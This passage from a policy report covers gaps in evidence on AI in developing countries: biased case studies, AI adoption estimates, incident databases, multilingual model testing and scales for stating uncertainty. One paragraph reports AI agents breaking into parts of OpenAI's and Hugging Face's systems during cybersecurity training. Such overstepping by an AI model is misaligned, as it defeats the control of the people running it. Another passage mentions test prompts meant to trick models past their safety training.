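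Others have also strengthened the Panel's wording when repeating it, turning a finding about what is possible into a recommendation. In the passage that Xinhua quotes, the Panel says that countries "can" build local expertise and adapt open models. Boechat writes that the Panel "urged" them to build systems suited to their own needs, although the Panel says it does not make recommendations.

In future briefs, the Panel could state in a short methods box how many examples its members considered, who proposed them and why they kept the ones they used. The Panel could also include one failed project for every few successes. Governments may not want their failures in a UN document, but the Panel could describe a project without naming the country, or use one that a national auditor has already publicly criticised.

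### Evidence from many countries at once

There are more than 130 developing countries, too many for individual case studies to cover them all. Two larger projects each use a standard set of questions to collect information country by country. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, helps governments carry out readiness assessments, which examine how prepared a country is to follow UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. The Global Index on Responsible AI, led by a research team based in South Africa, scores countries on what their governments and other organisations do to protect people from harmful uses of AI.

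| | UNESCO readiness assessments | Global Index on Responsible AI |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Questions on law, society, the economy, science and education, and technology, plus local consultations | The same questionnaire in every country, with documents as evidence |
| Coverage | More than 60 countries had started one by 2025, but fewer had published a report | 138 countries and territories in the first edition, published in 2024 |
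| Local researchers | National experts work with the government and UNESCO | Researchers in each country, with regional teams that support them |
| Result | A long report on each country, with recommendations | Scores on 19 topics |
| Main strength | Detail and context | Comparison between countries |
| Main limit | The government has to agree to take part | A score can reward a policy that nobody enforces |

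The UNESCO reports are closer to case studies. A national expert can explain, for instance, that a country has a data protection law but its regulator has six staff. The government's cooperation gives the expert access to officials and internal documents, but it also lets the government influence the text. Governments with something to hide may never ask for an assessment.

The Global Index can include countries without their governments' permission, even those that would rather not take part. Its scores are easy to compare, but they rest largely on public documents, so a government that publishes a lot may score higher than an equally careful one that publishes little. The first edition covered evidence from late 2021 to late 2023, which is already old for a subject that changes this fast.

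Both projects describe laws, institutions and policies, but neither measures whether AI has helped or harmed anyone. A high score therefore doesn't show that benefits software treats people fairly, but an assessor could use scores to choose cases. Two countries with similar incomes and very different scores would make a good pair for studying whether oversight reduces wrongful decisions. The assessor could read the UNESCO reports on both, if they exist, before sending anyone there.

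### How regional findings reach a global summary

The IPCC and IPBES have both had to turn regional evidence into a few pages for governments. They did it in different ways.

The IPCC's sixth report included seven regional chapters in its volume on impacts, including ones on Africa, Asia, Central and South America, and small islands. Each chapter has its own authors and begins with a list of its findings. The volume's summary draws on these chapters and on others about subjects such as food and health. It cites the supporting chapter sections after each statement, so readers can trace a claim about small islands to the evidence for it. One figure in the summary lists regions against types of impact and marks the combinations for which evidence is limited, so policymakers who read only the summary can see where the gaps are.

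IPBES published four regional reports in 2018, on Africa, the Americas, Asia and the Pacific, and Europe and Central Asia, and followed them with a global assessment in 2019. The four regional teams used the same framework and a similar chapter structure, so the global assessment could compare their answers to similar questions. More than 500 experts worked on the regional reports for about three years, which is far more labor than the UN Panel can commit.

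The Panel could borrow the structure on a smaller scale. For each region, it could publish two pages of answers to the same five or six questions, such as who uses AI at work and which harms people have reported. The Panel would then include a general statement in the executive summary only if the regional pages agreed, or if it could explain why they differed. It would list the supporting regions after each statement. This would make it much less likely that a finding about health workers in Kenya and Rwanda would be presented as a finding about "low-resource settings".

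Regional chapters can hide differences between countries as well as reveal them. "Asia" includes Japan and Afghanistan, and a chapter on Africa may rely mainly on Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa because researchers have studied them most. Grouping countries by a relevant shared feature is sometimes more useful than grouping them by region. For a chapter on AI and outsourced office work, for example, the Philippines has more in common with Kenya than with Mongolia.

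### Who gains from a case study, and who is at risk?

Researchers from rich countries sometimes collect data and leave, and the people they studied never see the results. Critics call this "helicopter research". It strongly affects who builds expertise. In the Africa chapter of its sixth assessment report, the IPCC cites an estimate that 78% of the funding for climate research on Africa between 1990 and 2020 went to institutions in Europe and North America, and less than 15% to African ones.

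An assessment that asks for more case studies could make this worse, because foreign universities can respond fastest. Assessors could apply the *Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings*, which an EU-funded project published in 2018. The code calls for local people to have a say in what the research is about, for local researchers to take part from design to publication, and for participants to hear about the findings in a form they can understand.

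Credit should match the work. Someone who recruits participants, translates the interviews and explains what the answers mean has done much of the analysis and should be an author. An acknowledgement won't help them get their next grant. But assessors should not treat a local author's name as proof of a fair partnership, since a foreign team can add one at the last minute. A short statement of who did what is more informative.

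Consent is harder to get in research on AI systems than in research on many other subjects. Brant and colleagues report that all their participants gave written consent and that the hospital's ethics committee approved the study. But a researcher studying benefits software may be analysing records of people who never knew that an algorithm had assessed them. People who depend on a clinic or a welfare office may also feel unable to refuse. Researchers can make refusal easier by having someone from outside the clinic or office ask for consent, and by telling people clearly that their care or payments will not change if they refuse.

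Participants should also know where their data will go. A company that helps run a study may want to keep the recordings to train its next model. If so, the consent form has to mention it, and people should be able to join the study without agreeing to that use. Local universities also need access to the data so they can check the results and continue the work after the foreign team has left.

Some of the most valuable case studies criticise a government, and the people who write them may lose their jobs or go to prison. Leaving out their names can protect them but also denies them credit. Authors should decide whether to be named, and should be able to change their minds before publication. Removing names may not be enough if only three people in a ministry could have known the facts. In that case, an assessor may have to leave out details or rely on a document that is already public.

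Fear, like self-promotion, can bias a collection of case studies towards success stories. If critics in one country cannot write safely, the only case studies from there will be favourable, and the country may look like a model for others. Asking for more submissions won't correct this, but assessors can interview people who have left the country and tell readers that nobody there was free to report a failure.

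## Who can fill the gaps in data on developing countries?

National statistical offices could fill many of the gaps, because they already interview households and businesses. AI companies, regulators, journalists and universities have or could collect most of the rest. The UN Panel may not do new research, but it can say which numbers are missing and who could supply them. Assessors need these numbers to judge how typical a case study is.

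A gap has to be specific before anyone can fill it. A funder could budget for and schedule two questions about chatbots in Malawi's next household survey, but not "more research on Africa".

### How many people use AI?

According to Boechat, the UN Panel reported in its November 2026 brief that 28.8% of working-age people in the global North and 16.2% in the global South used generative AI between April and June. The same figures appear in a report that Microsoft released on 21 September, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

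Microsoft did not ask anyone whether they used AI. It estimates the figures mainly from what people do on Windows computers, using a method that five of its researchers describe. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, set out these steps:

1. Count the share of Windows users who visit any of 19 AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepSeek.
2. Multiply by an estimate of how many working-age people have a computer or tablet.
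3. Estimate the number of phone users from the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic.
4. Add the two groups and subtract the likely overlap.

Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) counts anyone with at least one visit as a user, so it groups people who tried a chatbot once with people who use one all day.

The second step can greatly affect the result for countries with few computers. Microsoft does not use the number of devices per person directly, but rescales it:

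`scaled access = 0.9 × (country − lowest) / (90th percentile − lowest) + 0.1`

In an invented example, the lowest country has 0.02 devices per working-age person and the country at the 90th percentile has 1. A country with 0.05 devices per person then gets a scaled access of 12.8%. If 30% of its Windows users use AI and it has twice as much mobile traffic as desktop traffic, the formula gives an AI user share of 11.2%. With the unscaled 5%, the result would be 4.5%. Misra and colleagues added the constant 0.1 because estimates for such countries would otherwise be unrealistically low. That may be right, but it makes the estimates depend most on an assumption in the countries with the least data.

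Many African countries do not have their own figure for AI use. In the 2025 paper, Nigeria, Ghana, Mali and at least eight of their neighbours all have the same regional average, 8.71%. Burundi appears to have 55% of its internet users on AI, compared with 45% in France, but only because its figure is an East African average divided by Burundi's very low internet access. An assessor who quoted the table without reading its notes could wrongly report Burundi as a world leader in AI use.

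Misra and colleagues leave such countries out of their main comparison of internet users. In the 15 remaining countries with the least internet access, an average of 23% of people online used AI, compared with 20% elsewhere. They conclude that the main obstacle in these countries is access rather than lack of interest. This is plausible, and Boechat reports that about two billion people were still offline in 2026. But people who are online in a poor country are probably richer and better educated than those who are not, so those who come online later may be slower to take up AI.

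Microsoft's figures also show how the choice of measure affects whether a gap appears to be growing:

| Period | North | South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

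In its report on 2025, Microsoft (2026) wrote that adoption grew nearly twice as fast in the North as in the South. This is true in percentage points (1.8 against 1.0), but relative to each group's starting level, growth was almost the same (7.9% and 7.6%). In its report on early 2026, Microsoft (2026) again described a widening gap. An assessment could fairly report that the gap has widened in percentage points, while the ratio of adoption in the North to adoption in the South has hardly changed.

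### Surveys and developers' own reports

Household surveys give quite different answers from Microsoft's. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, and Cetic.br, a Brazilian research centre that surveys internet use, both asked people in 2025 whether they used generative AI:

| | Microsoft's estimate, 2025 paper | Survey, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 26.7% | 48.4% |
| Italy | 25.8% | 19.9% |
| Bulgaria | 25.4% | 22.5% |
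| Romania | 15.3% | 17.8% |
| Brazil, internet users only | 18.3% | 32% |

By Microsoft's estimate, Danes were hardly more likely than Bulgarians to use AI, but in the surveys they were more than twice as likely, possibly because Microsoft moves its estimates towards the world average where few people share their usage data, as is common in parts of Europe. Microsoft also has little direct data on phone use, and many people in Brazil go online only by phone. The surveys have limits too, since they cover slightly different ages and people can forget or misreport what they used. But differences this large are a reason not to rank countries by the Microsoft figures alone.

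Most developing countries have no surveys of AI use to compare. Misra and colleagues note that surveys of individual AI use are scarce outside the United States, which is one reason they built their measure. It covers 147 economies, far more than any survey of AI use, and can show a change within weeks.

AI developers have a third kind of data, on the use of their own products. In a September 2025 study of ChatGPT, OpenAI reported that by May of that year, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. The same month, Anthropic published an index that divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people. A score of 1 means average use. India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2.

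These results can all be correct. A product with few users in a country can still grow quickly there. Anthropic counts conversations, so one programmer in Bengaluru who uses Claude heavily can count for more than dozens of people who ask one question a week. Each company also has data only on its own customers. Claude is not available in China, and even Microsoft's list of 19 tools leaves out Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots.

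Shared phones, use without an internet connection and virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide where a user is, affect the three sources differently:

| | Microsoft's estimate | Household survey | Developers' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several people share a phone | Assumes phone use of AI follows general web traffic | Counts each person, if the interviewer asks each one | May count a whole family as one account |
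| Use without an internet connection | Misses it | Counts it, if the question covers it | Mostly miss it |
| VPNs | May distort the web-traffic data | Unaffected, unless people are afraid to answer | May place the user in another country |

People can use AI without an internet connection by calling an AI voice line or by running a small model they have already downloaded to a phone. A farmer who asks her nephew to put a question to ChatGPT is harder to count. She benefits from AI or suffers from its errors, but only a survey could detect this indirect use.

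Two questions would identify most of these people. Interviewers could first ask whether, in the last three months, the person had used a chatbot or voice assistant on any device, or had asked someone else to use one for them. They could then ask what it was used for. People may not know that a bank's helpline uses AI, so interviewers would need to name the main services in the country.

The sample does not need to be large. If 10% of adults use AI, a survey of 5,000 people gives a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. Interviewing neighbours together can easily double the variance, which would raise the margin to about 1.2 points. Either margin is much smaller than the difference between the Microsoft and survey figures for Brazil. Statistical offices could add the questions to surveys they already run, and the World Bank could add them to its Global Findex, which already asks adults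 in about 140 economies about phones and internet use.

### Jobs and businesses

According to the International Labour Organization (ILO), well over half of the world's workers are in informal employment, meaning they lack legal or social protection through their job. Payroll and tax records miss most of them, but household labour force surveys include them because interviewers visit homes rather than companies. These surveys record what work people do, for how many hours and often for what pay, but few yet include questions about AI.

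Timing and sample size limit what such surveys can show. Some low-income countries conduct them years apart, while AI tools change in months. A survey of 5,000 people might include only 100 young office workers. If half of them used AI, the margin of error would be about 10 points even in a simple random sample, too wide for the survey to detect a decline in hiring like the one the American payroll study found.

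Some middle-income countries can do better. India has published monthly labour force estimates since 2025. Brazil's main labour survey returns to the same homes for five quarters, so it could show whether a bookkeeper who started using AI kept her job. Brazil also has official records of every formal job, which would let researchers repeat the American comparison of occupations at low cost. These records don't cover informal workers, who make up more than one third of Brazil's workers.

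The World Bank's Enterprise Surveys cover businesses in most developing countries but include only formal companies with at least five employees. A tailor in Accra with one apprentice is too small and probably not registered. The Bank has reached such businesses in some cities by sending field staff to list every business on randomly chosen blocks. It has also surveyed companies in countries such as Senegal, Vietnam and Brazil on which technologies they use for particular tasks. This is more informative than asking whether a company "uses AI", because an owner may say yes when the accounting program includes a chatbot that nobody uses.

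Without such data, international bodies estimate which jobs AI could affect. In May 2025, the ILO and NASK, a Polish research institute, estimated that a quarter of the world's workers were in occupations with some exposure to generative AI. The share was 34% in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones. But the tasks in each occupation came from a Polish list of nearly 30,000, and the 1,640 workers who helped to rate them were all employed in Poland. If a secretary in Dhaka spends more of her day on paper files and visitors than one in Warsaw, the ILO-NASK index overstates how much of her job AI could do.

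An earlier study by the ILO and World Bank adjusted for one such difference in Latin America and found that 26–38% of jobs there were exposed to AI, but that poor access to digital technology held back nearly half of the jobs that AI could make more productive. The next step would be to ask workers in several developing countries what they do at work each day. The ILO could design a short survey module for national offices to run. Online work platforms could help cover freelancers, whose clients may all be abroad, by publishing monthly figures on jobs and pay by country.

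### Incidents

Surveys cannot replace records of what has gone wrong with particular AI systems. The best-known records are the volunteer-supported AI Incident Database; AIAAIC, a similar public collection; and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find incidents in news articles. All three depend heavily on the press, and the OECD monitor has relied on articles in English.

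This dependence can create a large difference between two countries that are equally affected. Suppose that 1,000 people in each are harmed by AI scams. (The example is invented.)

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that journalists report | 5% | 2% |
| Share of those reports that appear in English | 90% | 10% |
| Incidents in the database | 45 | 2 |

In the database, Country A seems to have more than 20 times as many incidents as Country B. Most of the difference comes from language, since newspaper coverage in the two countries differs by a factor of only 2.5. A government official in Country B might cite the database as proof that the country has no problem.

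Reliance on English-language news also makes coverage uneven among developing countries. Newspapers in India, Kenya and Nigeria publish much of their news in English, so a database is more likely to contain an incident in Lagos than a similar one in Abidjan or Maputo. Telangana's cancelled ration cards, for example, reached readers abroad through an English-language article, while a Portuguese-language radio report about a Mozambican welfare system might never be heard outside the country. Incidents that journalists cannot easily see, such as a bank's software wrongly refusing loans, are missing from the data for all countries.

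Counting entries by country cannot measure this skew alone, because countries differ in how much AI they use. Dividing by the number of AI users would help a little, but the user figures also contain errors. In a better test, local researchers in a few countries would search one month of newspapers, court records and radio archives in the main languages, then check how many of the incidents they found were already in the databases. If the databases had 60% of the incidents found in Kenya and 5% of those found in Senegal, assessors would know not to compare the two countries' totals.

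Several groups could collect the missing reports of AI incidents. Mobile-money companies receive complaints about fraud, and consumer and data-protection regulators receive complaints about unfair treatment by software. Digital rights groups such as Paradigm Initiative in Africa and Derechos Digitales in Latin America already document cases. In 2025 the OECD proposed a common form for reporting incidents, with 29 items, only seven of them compulsory. Translating the form into Swahili or Bengali would cost little. Persuading a bank to report its own failures would be harder, so regulators might have to require reports or promise confidentiality.

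### Tests in more languages

Model testing is easier to organise than incident reporting, because testers do not have to wait for something to go wrong. In early 2025, Singapore's AI safety institute led an exercise with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested two openly available models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

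The team translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Both a language model and human reviewers judged the answers. The models' safeguards varied by language and by type of harm, and so did the automatic judge's agreement with the humans. That disagreement matters for any multilingual test graded by a language model, because a judge that misreads Telugu may pass a dangerous answer. The team also found that prompts need cultural adaptation as well as translation. For example, a question about tax fraud makes little sense in other countries if it names a form that exists only in the United States.

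If the team spread the prompts evenly, there were only about 130 for each combination of language and type of harm. At a 90% success rate, that gives a margin of error of about five percentage points, so small differences between languages could be due to chance. Kenya was the only African country in the group, and Swahili was the only language native to sub-Saharan Africa. Amharic, Hausa, Bengali and Indonesian, each with tens of millions of speakers or more, were not included.

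Translated tests can also keep the cultural and geographic focus of the original. Researchers led by the company Cohere examined a sample of questions from MMLU, a widely used English test of general knowledge, and found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture. Of the questions that required geographic knowledge, about 85% were about North America or Europe. A model could score well on a perfect Hausa translation and still do poorly on questions about northern Nigeria.

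Tests written by local people avoid this. INCLUDE, for example, uses questions from local school and professional exams in 44 languages. For AfriMed-QA, contributors from more than 60 medical schools in 16 African countries wrote or supplied about 15,000 medical questions. According to UNIN, the UN Panel finds in its brief that test sets developed with native speakers let countries assess how systems perform in their own languages and contexts.

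*Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026) gives an example from Malawi of an error that such tests could catch. If a pregnant woman says her water has broken, a model might translate this into English as "thrown away water". A nurse relying on the translation might not realise that the woman was in labour.

A large effort to make AI usable in poorly served languages began in September 2026. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists 60 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the World Bank, Senegal's digital ministry and Masakhane, the African language network. They want an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of these languages to be able to use AI by text and voice within five years. They plan to build shared language data and measure progress with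 common tests.

The Gates Foundation's joint statement *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* calls for collecting data with people's consent and making data that nobody owns available to every developer. Openness is good for training but a problem for testing, because a model may train on the answers to a public test. A university in Addis Ababa, for example, could publish half of an Amharic test, keep the other half private, and run the private half on each new model itself.

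### What did the summits promise?

At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, foreign and Indian AI companies made two voluntary commitments that address these gaps. The first is to share anonymised statistics on AI use to help governments make policy on jobs and skills. The second is to strengthen tests across languages and cultures, particularly for the global South. In their own declaration, governments supported a voluntary "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, tests and good practices.

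The usage commitment could be very valuable, since only the companies know how many people in Bolivia use their chatbots. But voluntary commitments let each company choose what to publish. An assessor would need every company to report monthly active users by country and language, counting phones and computers separately and using one clear definition of "active". Small countries need special rules to protect privacy. If only 40 people in Tuvalu use a product, a detailed table could identify some of them, so companies could combine the figures for neighbouring islands.

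The Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which Barbados and the UN hosted on 23 November, dealt more with incidents and money. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he said more openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another. Near misses rarely make the news, so requiring companies to report them would add information that the current databases cannot collect.

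*古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026) reports that Guterres also wanted shared terms and evaluations that countries can compare. Without shared terms, Jamaica might count a failed scam as an incident while Ghana counts only scams that cost someone money, and their totals would measure different things.

In their Call to Action, participants at Bridgetown urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. They also proposed regional pools of the processors that run AI models, which could let a university in Port of Spain test models it could not otherwise afford to run. Xinhua's report mentions no sums or deadlines for the investment. Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so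 his successor and the member states will have to find the money.

### Who pays, and who chooses the questions?

Much of the money for AI research in developing countries comes from a few foreign donors. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office are two of the main public donors. In 2023 they and other partners, including the Gates Foundation, announced an £80 million programme on AI for development, with a focus on Africa. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation committed $1 billion to AI for health, education and small farmers. Technology companies also provide funding, such as Google's support for a project to record more than 150,000 hours of speech from every district in India, according to Pollard.

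Cuts in aid have already damaged some of the surveys that could have included questions on AI. The United States ended its funding for the Demographic and Health Surveys in early 2025, before it closed its aid agency, USAID. These surveys had collected comparable data in about 90 countries since the 1980s, mostly on health, though recent ones also included questions about phones and internet use. The Gates Foundation provided interim support to finish some that were under way. Britain is reducing its aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027. There seems to be no public total for how much of the lost money would have gone to AI research, but countries that cannot afford their next household survey also lose the chance to use it to collect data on AI.

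When public donors withdraw, foundations and companies have more influence over what researchers study. The Gates Foundation's billion dollars is for uses of AI that it hopes will help people. A Kenyan economist who wants to test a farming chatbot can probably find a grant more easily than one who wants to know whether AI has cut pay for data workers in Nairobi. Even if both did excellent work, an assessment based on funded research would cover benefits more than harms. The UN Panel could reduce this bias by publishing a list of questions that nobody has funded.

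Donors can also favour questions with quick answers. Testing a model in Hausa takes weeks, but studying whether pupils who used it learned more takes at least a school year. Statistical offices need steady budgets more than they need another pilot project.

Companies have a more direct conflict of interest. Several of the largest AI developers belong to the language coalition, and its tests will measure their products. A developer that helps choose the languages may prefer those in which its model already does well. Local members such as Masakhane, AI4Bharat and Data Science Nigeria could balance this, but only if they have real influence over decisions. The Gates Foundation says the coalition will settle its governance over the coming year. The coalition could let local members write and score the tests, while companies provide money and access to their models but have no vote on the results.

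Companies can also share faulty data by mistake. In 2021, Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to academics left out about half of its American users. Researchers had used the dataset for months before one of them found the error by comparing it with figures Facebook had published elsewhere. A national survey could provide the same kind of check on usage data from AI companies. If a company reported two million users in Ghana and the statistical office found six million people who said they used its chatbot, both would have a reason to look for the mistake.

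## What can an assessment conclude when the evidence is thin?

An assessment can still report what a few studies found, where they took place and how confident the assessors are that the findings apply elsewhere. Better surveys and incident reports will take years, but the UN Panel's next annual report is due in May 2027. Many of its statements about developing countries will therefore rest on thin evidence, meaning few, small or weak studies. Climate and health assessors have long had this problem, and AI assessors can use many of their methods for handling it.

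### "No evidence of harm" and "evidence of no harm"

If nobody has checked whether a benefits system in Mozambique wrongly rejects families, there is no evidence of harm. The system may work perfectly, or it may reject thousands of families by mistake. Evidence of no harm exists only if somebody looked in a way that would probably have revealed a serious problem, and found none. The Danish study of chatbots and pay comes close to meeting this standard, because its data ruled out average effects on earnings and hours larger than 2%.

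Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the Safety Report that there is "no clear evidence" that chatbot use causes any particular mental health issue, but they say in the same sentence that systematic studies are lacking. A summary could easily quote only the first part, which would make a lack of research look like evidence of safety.

The UN Panel avoided this mistake in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (September 2026). The brief is about AI agents that broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and another AI company, Hugging Face, during OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests. On the summary page, the Panel says it does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It adds in the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that it does not treat this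 uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Assessors could write about the Mozambican benefits system in the same way.

The rule of thumb for checking rejected search records, known as the rule of three, also shows how much reassurance a tool's clean record gives. If 30 clinics have used a tool without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 10% (3 ÷ 30). The exact figure comes from asking which failure rate would produce 30 clean results in a row only 5% of the time:

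`(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 9.5%`

To rule out a failure rate above 1%, assessors would need about 300 clinics without a failure.

The rule assumes that the clinics are independent and that someone would have noticed a failure. Neither is safe to assume in a pilot project, where one company may supply all the clinics and nobody may follow up the patients:

| Clean record | Highest plausible failure rate (95% bound) |
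|---|---|
| 30 independent clinics, every failure noticed | 9.5% |
| 30 independent clinics, half of failures noticed | 19% |
| 30 clinics in three groups, each of which succeeds or fails together | 63% |
| 30 clinics, nobody checked | 100% |

The rule also applies only to places like those in the sample, so thirty results without a failure in Nairobi can't be used to put an upper limit on the failure rate in Turkana.

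### The IPCC's confidence scale

The IPCC gives its authors a standard vocabulary for uncertainty, which it last revised substantially in 2010. Authors first judge the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then judge the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these two judgements to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high.

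The IPCC does not prescribe a level for each combination. It says only that confidence rises with both evidence and agreement. One reasonable way to fill in the scale would be:

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Low to medium | Medium to high | High to very high |
| Medium agreement | Low | Medium | Medium to high |
| Low agreement | Very low | Low | Low to medium |

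A second set of terms expresses probability. "Very likely" means a chance of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. Authors normally use these terms only when they have high confidence in the evidence. "Low confidence" therefore means that the authors do not know enough to say how likely something is, not that they think it is "unlikely".

Rating evidence and agreement separately is useful for poorly studied regions. Two small studies of Ugandan clinics that reach the same result are limited evidence with high agreement. Twenty studies that contradict one another have low agreement, and more research of the same kind may not resolve it. In its 2021 summary on the physical science of climate change, the IPCC marked this difference on a map of 45 inhabited regions. Heavy rainfall had increased in 19 of them. In eight, the evidence conflicted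 about the type of change, and in 18, many of them in Africa and Latin America, there was too little data or literature to say. The map labelled those 18 separately, so readers could see that missing evidence did not mean heavy rainfall was unchanged there.

The confidence scale has a weakness when applied to AI, where most chapters cover subjects rather than regions. Forty consistent studies from the United States and Europe would count as robust evidence with high agreement, so authors could write that AI raises office workers' output (high confidence). The procedure doesn't require them to check whether this holds in Dhaka, so it is up to them to name the place in the sentence.

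Authors can also misuse the scale. When the InterAcademy Council reviewed the IPCC in 2010, it found that some authors had assigned high confidence to statements with little evidence behind them. The IPCC now expects authors to explain in the chapter how they arrived at each confidence level. An AI assessment would gain little from adopting the labels without the explanations.

### GRADE and indirect evidence

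Health researchers use a system called GRADE, which does ask whether evidence comes from the right place. The World Health Organization and Cochrane both use it. Assessors rate each outcome separately as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. In the standard version, evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Assessors then lower the rating by one or two levels for any of five reasons:

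| Reason | What the assessor asks | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Could flaws in the study have produced the result? | Many pupils missed the final test |
| Inconsistency | Do the studies disagree without a clear reason? | A business adviser helps some owners and harms others |
| Indirectness | Do the people, tool, comparison or outcome differ from those in question? | A trial in Nairobi, a question about Turkana |
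| Imprecision | Is the range of plausible results too wide? | 28 correct diagnoses out of 30 |
| Publication bias | Are unfavourable studies missing? | Donors publish only successful pilots |

Observational evidence can also move up, for instance if the effect is very large or if it grows steadily with the amount of use.

The Nigerian trial of after-school chatbot sessions supports some claims better than others. For the claim that such sessions raise test scores in Benin City's state schools with computer labs, the evidence starts at high, but an assessor might lower it to moderate because so many pupils missed the test. For the same claim about state schools in Ghana, the assessor would probably take off another level for indirectness, from moderate to low. For rural schools without computers, the assessor might take off two levels for indirectness instead of one, leaving the evidence at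 very low.

Assessors should lower a rating for indirectness only if the difference between where a study was done and where its result is being applied could plausibly change that result. For example, they don't need to lower the rating for a model's score on an English science test when applying it to Peru. They should also apply the same standard to studies from every country. An assessor who discounts a Kenyan trial when writing about "clinics worldwide", but accepts an American one at full value, misapplies GRADE.

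Under GRADE, much of the research on AI in developing countries would start with a low rating and quickly fall to very low, because it consists of case studies, audits and interviews. If nearly every finding about Africa had the same bottom rating, readers could not use the ratings to distinguish stronger findings from weaker ones. GRADE-CERQual, a related system for interviews and observation, avoids this by having its users ask how well the studies were done, whether the data fit the finding, whether there are enough data, and how relevant the settings are. By that standard, the observations of nurses in eleven Thai clinics could support fairly high confidence that poor lighting and slow connections disrupted eye screening there.

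### What scale do the AI assessments use?

The UN Panel and the Safety Report both rely on ordinary words, and neither appears to use a fixed scale. In the Preliminary Report, the UN Panel writes that AI "may" narrow skill gaps, that evidence on governance instruments "remains thin", and that science "cannot yet say with confidence" whether gains on single tasks will add up to gains for whole economies. Careful readers can learn a lot from such phrases, but they cannot tell whether one "may" is stronger than another, since different working groups drafted different chapters.

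Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence in more detail in the Safety Report. They list evidence gaps in the sections on labour markets and human autonomy, for example, and say in the introduction which kinds of risk have strong empirical support and which rest on modelling or laboratory work. They also write that AI adoption across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America "likely" remains below 10%, but they don't give a probability for "likely", which in an IPCC report means a chance of at least 66%.

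An AI assessment could easily combine the two older systems by stating the amount of evidence and the agreement, as the IPCC does, and then any deduction for indirectness, as health assessors do. A finding might then end "(robust evidence from the United States and Europe; low confidence elsewhere, because no study covers informal work)". Doing this for every sentence would make a report hard to read, so it makes most sense for each chapter's main findings and everything in the executive summary.

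### How pooling can bring back the skew

Statisticians can improve a weak estimate for one place by combining it with results from others. This standard method, called partial pooling, is often sensible, but it can let rich-country results influence the estimate for a region that assessors were trying to describe separately.

Suppose the only study of an AI assistant in West Africa finds that it raises output by 2%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. (The standard error is the typical distance between a study's result and the truth due to chance.) The world average is 10%. Pooling takes a weighted average of the two figures, and the weights depend on how much the true effect varies between regions. If regions typically differ from the average by 3 points (the standard deviation), the calculation is:

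`weight on the regional study = 3² / (3² + 4²) = 0.36`

`pooled estimate = 0.36 × 2% + 0.64 × 10% = 7.1%`

If regions differ by 8 points, the regional study gets a weight of 0.8 and the pooled estimate is only 3.6%.

| | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Regional study alone | 2% | −6% to 10% |
| Pooled, if regions vary by 3 points | 7.1% | 2% to 12% |
| Pooled, if regions vary by 8 points | 3.6% | −3% to 11% |

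The whole range in the second row is above zero, so a reader would conclude that the assistant almost certainly helps workers in West Africa. But most of the evidence for that conclusion comes from other continents, and the effect measured in the only West African study was not distinguishable from zero.

Pooling can improve an estimate. A study with a standard error of 4 points could easily be wrong by 5, and if West Africa resembles the other regions, the pooled figure will usually be closer to the truth than the local one. But the world average and the estimate of how much regions vary both come from the other regions. If nearly all the studies come from rich countries with similar offices, the effect will seem to vary little. If the estimated standard deviation between regions were 1 point, the pooled estimate for West Africa would be 9.5%, and the local study would barely affect it.

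Assessors can guard against this by always printing the unpooled figure beside the pooled one and repeating the calculation with several values for the variation between regions. They can also pool results from more similar places. If the average in other lower-middle-income countries were 4%, the first calculation would give 3.3% instead of 7.1%. Assessors can also test the method by leaving out the results from a developing country with many studies, such as India, and checking how well it predicts them from the rest.

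The same problem can arise where no one mentions pooling, as it may have in Microsoft's estimates of AI use for Denmark and Bulgaria.

### Asking experts in a structured way

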